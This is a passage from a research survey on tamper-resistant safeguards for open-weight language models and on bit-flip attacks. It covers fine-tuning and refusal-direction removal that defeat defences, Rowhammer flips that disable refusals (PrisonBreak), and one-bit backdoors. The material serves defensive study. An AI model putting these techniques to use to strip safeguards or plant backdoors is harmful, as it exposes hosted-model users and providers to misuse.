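$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{A}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(A(\theta)\big)\Big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The average is over the simulated attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model handles ordinary text as before.

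Calculating exactly how a change to the starting weights affects the result of 64 further steps would take too much compute. TAR therefore computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, the same shortcut that adversarial weight perturbation uses. To save time, it also treats points along the 64-step path as shorter attacks, so one simulated run supplies many attacks.

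Tamirisa and colleagues chose an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy on dangerous text, meaning that the model spreads its predictions almost evenly over all possible next words. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step. When $L_{\text{TR}}$ instead rewarded the model for making the attacker's own loss high, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which it quickly fell again.

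They tested each protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 24 or 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with the best of four other methods.

| Subject | Accuracy without defence | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
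| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The protection is substantial, but the model also loses a substantial amount of general knowledge. A version of TAR designed to preserve refusals gave much less protection. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

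These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and Qi and colleagues tested that claim on the models released by the defence's developers. Like the original tests, theirs used only fine-tuning attacks, but they varied the order of the training examples, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the data and the wording of the test prompts. Small changes like these were enough to make the defence fail.

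Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a bug in their data loader. It ignored the random seeds they set and used a default one, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. After they fixed the bug, the defence held consistently for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the examples. They also found dangerous material in the dataset meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, which had left the model vulnerable to attacks that used only prompts. Retraining on clean data removed that weakness.

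The surviving protection therefore lasts for hundreds of training steps rather than thousands, and is weaker against attacks unlike those rehearsed in training. The revised model poorly resisted some attacks that used unfamiliar learning rates and some that trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An attack that trained first on harmless text and then on dangerous text raised accuracy to 58.7 per cent. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the inner loop, accuracy fell to 29.7 per cent. Developers can fix a known weakness this way only before they release the model.

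### Turning harmful activations into noise

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that tries to remove the information harmful fine-tuning would build on. It trains the model on refusals, raises the prediction loss on harmful answers, and pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. If those activations no longer carry useful information about the harmful subject, the attacker's gradients should be of little use for fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers.

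According to Qi and colleagues, the original tests found that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper also reports that the same 10,000 examples broke the defence when the learning rate was raised to $3\times10^{-4}$, or when the model was trained on them for a second pass at $8\times10^{-5}$. At that lower rate, the defence held for three passes with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

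Qi and colleagues reran the original evaluation with the released model, the original code and the same data. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. Across five shuffled runs, this made the defence fail in some cases.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability when comparing RepNoise with another defence, BECON. In an attack with 20 passes through the data, RepNoise had a harmful score of 15.7 with the first seed, better than BECON's 27.5. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so a defence that works only on average or with one lucky seed gives little security.

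### Slowing later training through the weights' spectrum

Another approach tries to make harmful fine-tuning inefficient. Kuo and colleagues list several defences that make the attacker's optimisation problem ill-conditioned, including one called spectral deformation. A matrix's spectrum is its set of singular values, the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Changing these values can slow training without changing what the model computes.

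Suppose an attacker has to correct two errors, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\lambda_1a^2+\lambda_2b^2)$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$a\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda_1)a,\qquad b\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda_2)b$$

If both curvatures $\lambda$ are 1, a learning rate of 1 removes both errors, $a$ and $b$, in one step. Now suppose a layer passes two signals to the next layer, and the developer multiplies the first signal by 10 and divides the weight that receives it by 10. The output stays the same, but the curvature for that weight becomes 100. The attacker must now keep the learning rate below $2/100$, or $a$ grows with every step. At a rate of 0.01, each step shrinks $b$ by only 1 per cent, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 230 steps. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

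In this example, an attacker who reads the weights can undo the defence by dividing the signal by 10 and multiplying the receiving weight by 10. Many optimisers also adjust the step size for each weight separately. A developer can make the change harder to undo by stretching directions that mix many weights, but the attacker can compute a matrix's singular values from the public file. Slowing training leaves the harmful solution in place. It also hinders legitimate fine-tuning unless the developer can confine the slowdown to directions that only harmful data uses.

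A plateau, where the loss is almost flat around the released weights, has a similar effect. If the slope is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step moves a weight by 0.001, so crossing a plateau 0.5 wide takes 500 steps. Raising the learning rate tenfold cuts this to 50. A defence of this kind can look strong in a short test and fail soon after.

The later evaluations by Qi, Hossain, Kuo, Zloczower and their colleagues did not include a spectral defence, so they provide no independent evidence for or against this approach.

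### Longer training and wider searches

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold up when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied each of six defences to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

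Some defences worked better than others. VAA, which trains refusals under small weight changes and emphasises the examples the model handles worst, kept harmfulness low on the model Zephyr-7B throughout the attack. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is the aim of a self-destruction defence.

SEAM, a self-destruction defence that Kuo and colleagues tested, trains a model so that its gradient for harmful text, $g_h$, opposes its gradient for ordinary text, $g_c$. Let $g_h=(1,0)$ and $g_c=(-0.8,0.6)$. A step of size 0.1 against $g_h$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. An attacker who trains on both kinds of text uses the sum of the two gradients, $(0.2,0.6)$, and the same step size then lowers both losses by about 0.02. The coupling slows the attacker, but training on a mixture of data can still lower both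 losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely in TamperBench. Their nine attacks included fine-tuning on harmful, harmless and multilingual data, training on examples that already contain a jailbreak prompt, and altering activations while the model runs. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered a general test score by no more than a tenth. All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74.

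Five of those models were previously published protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general test score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. The team also applied seven defences to three base models themselves, and none resisted all the attacks while preserving general ability. These tests measured refusals, where TAR's developers had reported only a modest benefit, so they are weaker evidence of how well TAR safeguards biosecurity knowledge.

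The defences did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data. When tuned for this attack, Booster, which penalises the progress a simulated harmful step would make, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every defence tested. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found the same gap across the field, with developers often claiming resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps and outside testers finding that the best defences withstand several hundred.

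### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

A defence built to resist fine-tuning may fail against a simpler method. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested two such methods, removing the refusal direction from the weights and starting the model's answer with a few compliant words. Neither needs a training run. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered in one of their comparisons.

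| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR with refusal-removal training | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The last row adds Kuo and colleagues' own defence, which simulates removing the refusal direction during training. It helps, but most requests still succeed. Another comparison in the same paper, with the same base model and benchmark, gives only 26 per cent for TAR after the direction is removed, so TAR's resistance to this attack may depend heavily on how the developer trains it. SEAM did poorly in both comparisons.

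Again, the figures for removing the direction combine the successes of many edited versions of the model, but an attacker can succeed with fewer. In a test of SEAM and TAR, ten versions chosen in advance on a separate set of prompts achieved 85 per cent of the full search's success on average. Prefilled answers had a much smaller effect on the 8-billion-parameter models.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that testing only fine-tuning doesn't fully measure tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with fewer resources. These attacks work because most defences, like the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, suppress an ability without removing it.

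### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from the trained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

Their filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 relevant documents. It flags any training document containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set. A milder version, used in the final stage of training, uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated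 subjects.

The filtered models still substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences they tested could withstand. Those defences were versions of circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations for harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

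This is the strongest result of any method here, but it comes from the developers' own tests, and TamperBench did not cover defences based on missing knowledge. The models were weak by current standards, had no instruction training, and were tested only on short questions about a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. One attack on activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the models judged each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the models guess answers without teaching them biology.

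The attacks were also small in absolute terms. Each took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly one token of data for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle. The dangerous-knowledge benchmark and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

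### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can also give a filtered model the facts in the prompt, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included, because they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

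Circuit breaking complemented filtering because it made the models bad at using dangerous biology even when they were given text containing the answer. But none of the models, even those with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied such text.

How much this weakens filtering depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who already has the right paper can read it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool as the model. They designed their questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the questions test whether a model can look up an answer, not whether it could combine many papers into a workable plan or correct a beginner's mistakes. Those abilities might be much more valuable to an attacker.

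Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's general tendencies, such as its willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against specialist knowledge, such as a particular laboratory technique, because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to obey requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

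### Whether raising the cost is enough

Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance increases the effort and resources an attacker initially needs, but that someone can eventually get around it and it should supplement other protections. On this view, a safeguard is useful even if some attackers can remove it, because fewer people will manage to do so if it takes more expertise, computing or data.

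Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may raise costs in some cases, but argue that a safeguard against deliberate misuse must hold in the worst case. An attacker has no reason to choose the attack that the developer prepared for. The protection is therefore worth only

$$\min_{A\ \text{succeeds}}\text{cost}(A)$$

A defence might raise the number of fine-tuning steps needed from 10 to 1,000. But if attackers can still disable the safeguard by removing the refusal direction, which takes no training, the minimum effort required has not changed. The effort also matters less if one person can remove the safeguard and publish the altered model for everyone else to use.

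The critics have the better argument about deliberate attacks on refusals, since evaluations repeatedly found attacks that took less effort than the defenders had assumed. The defenders' case is stronger for accidental damage, because a customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work isn't looking for weaknesses in it. TamperBench offers some support for this, finding that CRL, a variant of circuit breaking, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious attacks.

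Filtering has the best chance of raising the minimum effort needed for a deliberate attack, because the attacker must supply the missing material, either as training data or in the prompt. This is a real obstacle only when the material is hard to find.

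## Bit flips in language models and one-bit backdoors, from 2024

Retraining a downloaded model does not change a copy that someone else is running, and an attacker who shares a machine with that copy may be able to flip only a few bits. Most early research on bit flips studied image classifiers. Language models have billions of weights, and many researchers expected their size and redundancy to protect them.

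### Why the first studies disagreed

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that a first study, by Almalky and colleagues (2025), adapted gradient-based search to language models but flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights, and found no obvious loss of performance. GenBFA (Das and colleagues, 2024) ruined models with 8-bit integer weights by flipping 3 to 10 bits. Three flips reduced Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 67 per cent to zero, according to *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

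Part of the disagreement comes from the number format. The top bit gives the sign in both floating point and int8, but flipping it can change the weight by different amounts. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1.27 and the attacker picks a weight of 0.01. In floating point, flipping the sign bit gives $-0.01$, a change of 0.02. In int8 with a step of 0.01, the stored value is 1, and flipping its top bit gives $-127$, which represents a weight of $-1.27$. That is a change of 1.28, 64 times as large.

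For the largest weight in the layer, however, a floating-point sign flip causes a larger change than any int8 flip. The sign flip turns 1.27 into $-1.27$, a change of 2.54, while an int8 flip can change a weight by at most 1.28. Sign flips could therefore do serious damage if the attacker chose large weights, but a gradient-guided search does not necessarily choose them.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, built an attack on this idea. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the damage depends mainly on the curvature $H_i$ of the loss with respect to each weight $\theta_i$. A sign flip changes the weight by $-2\theta_i$, so the loss rises by about

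$$\tfrac12(-2\theta_i)^2H_i=2\theta_i^2H_i$$

If the curvature is similar throughout a layer, flipping the signs of its largest weights does the most damage. The attack flips the signs of the largest weights in the first few layers, where an error passes through more layers before reaching the output. It uses no data or gradients.

Two such flips cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 50 MATH-500 problems from 78 per cent to zero. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The two flips were in different experts, yet they ruined whole answers. In a related test, flipping one exponent bit damaged an expert that processed part of the prompt. The reply was gibberish from the start, even though its first several tokens did not pass through that expert. Galil and colleagues infer that attention, which lets each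 token draw on earlier ones, carried the error forward.

The other two models needed more flips. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B took 32 sign flips to reach zero. Qwen3-4B took 14 when the attack could choose from all layers, but 30 flips in its first five blocks did almost nothing. A refined version, which runs the model forwards and backwards once on random input, cut these totals to 17 for Nemotron and 4 for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent. But when the refined version searched every layer of the 30-billion-parameter model, it did not cause a collapse within 100 flips. An attacker without data can't tell beforehand which setting will work, so the two-flip result is a best case.

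Random sign flips did far less damage. After 100 of them, Nemotron's score fell only from 94 to 92 per cent. Flips of exponent bits were much more harmful. Within the first five blocks, one well-chosen flip of the top exponent bit reduced the scores of all three models to zero, and one random flip of that bit reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's score to 6 per cent.

The tolerance in the first study therefore seems specific to its combination of format, search and the bits the attack could flip. It was reasonable evidence that gradient-guided sign flips do little harm, but not that language models resist bit flips in general.

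### Searching for one damaging bit

Flipping the top exponent bit is effective but easy to detect. In BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits that is widely used for language models, it turns 0.75 into about $2.6\times10^{38}$. Later calculations overflow, the program may crash, and checking the range of weights in the layer reveals the change. Guo and colleagues looked for a single flip that breaks the model while keeping the altered weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer.

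Their attack, SBFA, gives each weight a score. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for weight $w_i$, and $\Delta w_{i,b}$ the change from flipping bit $b$. The score is

$$|g_i|\,\max_b|\Delta w_{i,b}|\quad\text{with}\quad w_{\min}\le w_i+\Delta w_{i,b}\le w_{\max}$$

For example, a layer's weights might run from $-1$ to 1 and include a weight of 0.5. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of that weight would give 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than 0.001. Flipping the sign bit gives $-0.5$, the largest permitted change, so that flip determines the score.

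Computing this score for billions of weights would take too long, but the attacker can skip most of them because no permitted flip moves a weight by more than the width of its layer's range. The attacker keeps a list of the 100 best candidates and goes through each layer's weights from the largest gradient to the smallest. If the lowest score on the list is 0.02 and the layer's range is 1 wide, no weight with a gradient below 0.02 can make the list, so the attacker skips the rest of that layer. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The attacker then tries each of the 100 flips on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

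Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With weights stored in BF16, one bit flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any one of 52 different bit flips lowered the MMLU score below chance.

Int8 models were slightly harder to break. When the attack could alter only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B on one test and Gemma 3 12B on both, which took three to seven flips. But a quantized language model usually keeps some small sets of numbers, such as biases and normalisation values, in floating point, which preserves accuracy and uses little extra memory. When the attack could also alter these, one flip was enough in all 14 cases.

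A score of zero on a four-option test is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The tests counted only exact matches, so the damaged models had probably stopped producing valid answers. SBFA's flip would therefore escape a check of the weights' range, but it is noticeable in the model's output. *TFL*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), describes this kind of failure as easy for users to detect.

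### Wrong answers in readable text

An attack is less obvious if it makes the model's answers wrong but leaves its text fluent. Attacks usually damage a model by raising its prediction loss, but this also raises perplexity, which is the exponential of that loss, and the text turns to nonsense. Xu and colleagues avoided this by penalising only the words that give the answer.

They ask the intact model a few questions and collect the content words of its replies, leaving out articles, prepositions and the like. For the tallest mountain in the world, this set $K$ includes "Everest" and "Himalayas". The search then looks for flips that minimise

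$$\Big(\sum_i\sum_{t\in K}p(t\mid x,i)\Big)^2+\text{perplexity}$$

where $p(t\mid x,i)$ is the probability of word $t$ at position $i$ of the answer to question $x$. The first term drives out the right words and the second keeps the remaining text predictable. Two questions were enough to guide the search. After the attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain.

Fifty flips in the int8 version of that model reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7 to 7.6 per cent. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the answers at 63 out of 100, compared with 66 before the flips. The same number of flips with GenBFA reduced both scores to zero.

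However, the judge's instructions were very lenient, allowing 60 to 80 points for text that might be meaningless if a reader could recognise words or phrases in it. When asked for the boiling point of water, the damaged model replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. Perplexity on ordinary text also tripled. The output is readable, and some of it could pass for an ordinary mistake, but a regular user would probably notice that something was wrong.

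SilentStriker also shows how much the best bit to flip depends on the number format. In FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, the code 0000 stands for 0. Flipping its top bit gives $-0$, which is still zero, while flipping one of the other bits instead gives 8. Xu and colleagues saw no noticeable effect after 500 top-bit flips, but 40 flips badly damaged the model when they chose the bit that changed each weight the most.

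### Changing chosen answers

In TFL, the attacker picks a particular question and a false answer, then searches for bit flips that make the words of the false answer more probable. From the 100 best candidates, the attacker selects the flip that best balances progress on the false answer against losses on an unrelated test. In the main experiments, all the flips were in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

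Guo and colleagues flipped bits to change language models' answers to two questions, which asked for the first president of the United States and the highest mountain. Changing both answers took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The numbers were similar for int8 and BF16 weights. One flip was enough to make Qwen name William Henry Harrison as the first president.

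These were false answers that the models already found fairly plausible. Making Qwen give two invented answers, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", took 32 flips.

The targeted attack also had large side effects. After it, the three models answered between 36 and 52 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Xu and colleagues measured 71 to 75 per cent for intact int8 versions of the same models. The two teams' settings may differ, but a gap this wide suggests that changing two facts made the models lose many others. Reading and mathematics were less affected, but the Llama model's mathematics score fell to zero when the search could use every layer.

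### Making a model talk for longer

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in a language model's weights to make the end-of-sequence token, which ends a reply, less likely. Replies then run longer, and the provider pays for every extra token.

The last layer stores a row of weights for each token, and multiplying a row by the model's internal state gives that token's score $l$. BitHydra alters only the row for the end-of-sequence token. The relative probability of any two other tokens $i$ and $j$ at a given step stays the same, because it depends only on their own scores:

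$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=e^{\,l_i-l_j}$$

Suppose that at the end of an answer the end-of-sequence token has a score of 6 and the only serious alternative has a score of 3. The model then stops with a probability of about 95 per cent. If a bit flip lowers the first score to $-2$, that probability falls below 1 per cent, and the model continues generating text.

Yan and colleagues chose the bits by relaxing the problem to continuous variables constrained by a cube and a sphere, as in the earlier integer-programming attack on image classifiers, but they committed to one flip at a time. They tested ten quantized models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters on 100 ordinary requests and capped replies at 2,048 tokens. One to four flips made 90 to 100 per cent of the replies reach the cap. In Llama-3-8B, a single flip raised the average length from 260 tokens to 2,048.

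An attacker can also lengthen replies with specially written prompts, but then usually pays for the extra text. A flipped bit affects every customer's replies, and the provider or those customers pay instead. The attack is hard to hide, though, because a provider that tracks reply length would see nearly all replies reaching the limit.

### Disabling safety behaviour with at most 25 flips

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) used bit flips to stop models from refusing harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can do this more easily by fine-tuning, so the attack matters mainly against a copy that someone else hosts. If it succeeds, the hosted model answers any user's harmful requests without a special prompt.

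They tested ten open models from five families. Flipping between 5 and 25 bits made the models comply with 80 to 98 per cent of harmful requests, with little effect on their ordinary abilities. The search is a form of progressive bit search with a new objective. Rewarding only an agreeable opening worked badly, because the model either repeated the opening endlessly or gave it and then refused. The objective therefore also covers the text after the opening.

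Coalson and colleagues also found that bit flips that help an attack separately may not help it together, because each flip changes the effect of the next, so an attacker has to choose them in sequence. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in SilentStriker, where 20 flips chosen in two rounds of ten caused a sharp loss of accuracy but 50 chosen in one round did not.

Coalson and colleagues describe two ways to search for bits to flip. The hardware-agnostic search considers every bit and leaves the attacker to find suitable memory cells afterwards, which is realistic only if the memory is very prone to flips. In the hardware-aware search, the attacker first surveys the victim's memory and then considers only the bits they can flip there.

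They used the second method on the GDDR6 memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, building on GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on such memory. Graphics memory yielded far fewer usable flips than the main memory in earlier studies. The attack relied on just two physical bit locations but still made five models comply with 69 to 91 per cent of harmful requests. Two locations can be enough because a weak cell determines only a bit's position within a block of memory, so an attacker who can influence which block of the model is stored there has many weights to choose from.

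The test assumed that attacker and victim took turns on the same card, that the attacker could influence where the victim's weights were stored, and that error correction was off. Coalson and colleagues say that operators often leave it off because it can reduce available memory by up to 6 per cent and speed by up to 10 per cent.

The altered models stopped refusing, but their activations did not show the suppressed refusal direction that other jailbreaks produce. A check for that suppression might therefore miss this attack.

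### What the flip counts measure

| Attack | Model | Format | Flips | Effect | Test in real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | floating point | 2 | mathematics score falls from 78% to 0% | none reported |
| SBFA, Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BF16 or INT8 | 1 | MMLU score falls from about 68% to 0% | none reported |
| SilentStriker, Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | INT8 | 50 | mathematics score falls from 66% to 8%, text stays readable | none reported |
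| TFL, Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | INT8 or BF16 | 13 or 14 | two chosen answers change | DDR3, with a further trial on DDR4 |
| BitHydra, Yan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | quantized | 1 | every reply reaches the length limit | none reported |
| PrisonBreak, Coalson and colleagues | ten models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | FP16 | 5 to 25 | models answer 80–98% of harmful requests | GDDR6 graphics memory, five models, 69–91% |

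The number of flips an attack needs depends mostly on how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to keep. One flip is enough to break a model, because many different bits will do it. Changing two facts while leaving the rest roughly intact takes more flips. SilentStriker uses a fixed budget of 50 flips, but accuracy had already dropped sharply after 20.

In most rows of the table, the attacker could pick any bit. Finding one fatal bit among billions does not show that a particular computer's memory will flip it. TFL set up Rowhammer by DeepHammer's method and found about 5.5 million flippable bits in the memory modules it used. PrisonBreak's results are more informative because they include success rates with flips in actual memory.

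Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from BitHydra's, report in the preprint *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping one bit in the memory holding a model file cut accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero, and that the flip took as little as 31.7 seconds. They call the attack remote, but it involves gaining access to the victim's machine and running a program there.

They also claim that a single flip can make a model malicious enough to say that humans should be exterminated. Their search kept bits whose flips produced output that a classifier labelled harmful. These flips left the models with an average accuracy of 5 per cent, so the models were badly broken and had not acquired a coherent new aim. Both claims need independent confirmation.

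### One flipped bit and a trigger

Image classifiers remain the usual targets for bit-flip backdoors. Targeted Bit Trojan needed roughly 80 to 200 flips in a quantized network. OneFlip, an attack introduced by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed only one in a full-precision network. On average across four image datasets, the backdoor worked 99.6 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.06 per cent.

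OneFlip flips an exponent bit of a weight in the final layer. It avoids the top exponent bit, because flipping that bit would make the weight enormous and ruin the network for every input. In 32-bit floating point, 0.75 is $1.5\times2^{-1}$, with an exponent field of 126, or 01111110. Flipping the last of these bits gives 127, and the weight becomes $1.5\times2^0=1.5$, which is an ordinary value for a final-layer weight.

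Doubling one weight would do little by itself, so the attacker pairs it with a trigger designed to strongly activate the neuron that feeds the weight. Suppose the weight connects a neuron to the class "ship", and without this neuron's contribution the correct class leads "ship" by 20 points. On an ordinary image, the neuron's output is 0.4, so the flip raises its contribution from 0.3 to 0.6, which doesn't change the classification. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 20. This would add 15 points to "ship" before the flip, too few to overcome the lead, but adds 30 after it, so the network classifies the image as "ship".

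A test of such a backdoor has to rule out triggers that work without the flip. In the example, a stronger trigger, with an output of 30, would add 22.5 points and succeed even in the unaltered network, which would make it an ordinary input attack. The flip's contribution is the trigger's success rate after the flip minus its success rate before.

Like other backdoors, OneFlip requires the attacker to alter the input when the network is used. The network behaves almost exactly as before for everyone else, whereas the single flips of SBFA and BitHydra affect every user.

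### Fitting the backdoor to the chip

Flipping one bit is much easier than flipping 200, but it still requires a suitable weak cell in the victim's memory. For any particular bit, the chance of finding such a cell is at most about 1 in 35 per gibibyte in the least vulnerable DDR4 module that Abumandour and colleagues cite.

An attacker with several acceptable bits has much better odds. If 100 bits at different positions would all serve, and each has an independent 1 in 35 chance, the probability that at least one is available is

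$$1-(34/35)^{100}\approx94\%$$

In ROBBIN and BridgeHammer, two attacks from 2026, the attacker therefore first finds which bits a given chip can flip, then designs the backdoor around those flips. Attackers conventionally find the ideal bits in the model first, then look for memory that can flip them. DeepHammer and PrisonBreak's hardware-aware search had already worked from the available flips, for goals other than backdoors.

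Backdoors suit this approach because the attacker also controls the trigger. If none of the bit flips possible on the chip strengthens the link from one neuron to the chosen class, another flip may strengthen the link from a different neuron, and the attacker can design a trigger for that one instead. Starting from the real chip also helps with unwanted flips, because an attacker who knows which other cells will flip can check their effect on clean accuracy in advance.

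Weak cells differ between memory modules, so the attacker has to repeat the survey for every new machine and may also have to redesign the backdoor.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

The language-model attacks described so far all start from the victim's weights, and most also use gradients. This is realistic when the victim runs a public model. But many organisations fine-tune a public model privately, and the attacker then knows only the original. PrisonBreak's flips transferred to some extent between models with the same architecture and pre-training.

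Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Invisible Hands* that their attack needs only the victim's architecture. They estimate that the attacker needs about 34 gigabytes of memory for Llama-3-8B, compared with 68 for methods that compute gradients.

The attacker runs a public model with the same architecture on any public dataset and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the activations. Language models often have a few outlier activations, which are far larger than the rest and strongly influence the output. Within the chosen layer, each weight gets the score

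$$|W_{ij}|\,\|A_j\|$$

where $\|A_j\|$ measures the overall size of the activations that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 that receives activations of size 200 scores 100, while a weight of 1 that receives activations of size 2 scores only 2. The attacker tests a flip of the top bit in the highest-scoring weights and keeps the one that does the most harm. Outlier activations may also explain why SBFA can break a model without moving a weight outside its normal range, since even a modest change has a large effect when it multiplies a huge activation.

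Almalky and colleagues used one public dataset to search for bits to flip. They needed between 1 and 24 flips to reduce four 4-bit models to roughly the level of guessing on other multiple-choice tests. In Llama-2-7B, one flip lowered the MMLU score from 39.5 to 23.5 per cent. In 8-bit models, at most 16 flips ruined text generation. When they searched with different datasets, they found nearly the same weights.

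These results support the claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about weights because the reported tests vary the task and dataset, not the victim's weights. Two models with the same architecture but separate training would have their large weights and outlier activations in different places. These locations should carry over if the victim lightly fine-tuned the public model, but knowing only the architecture is unlikely to be enough.

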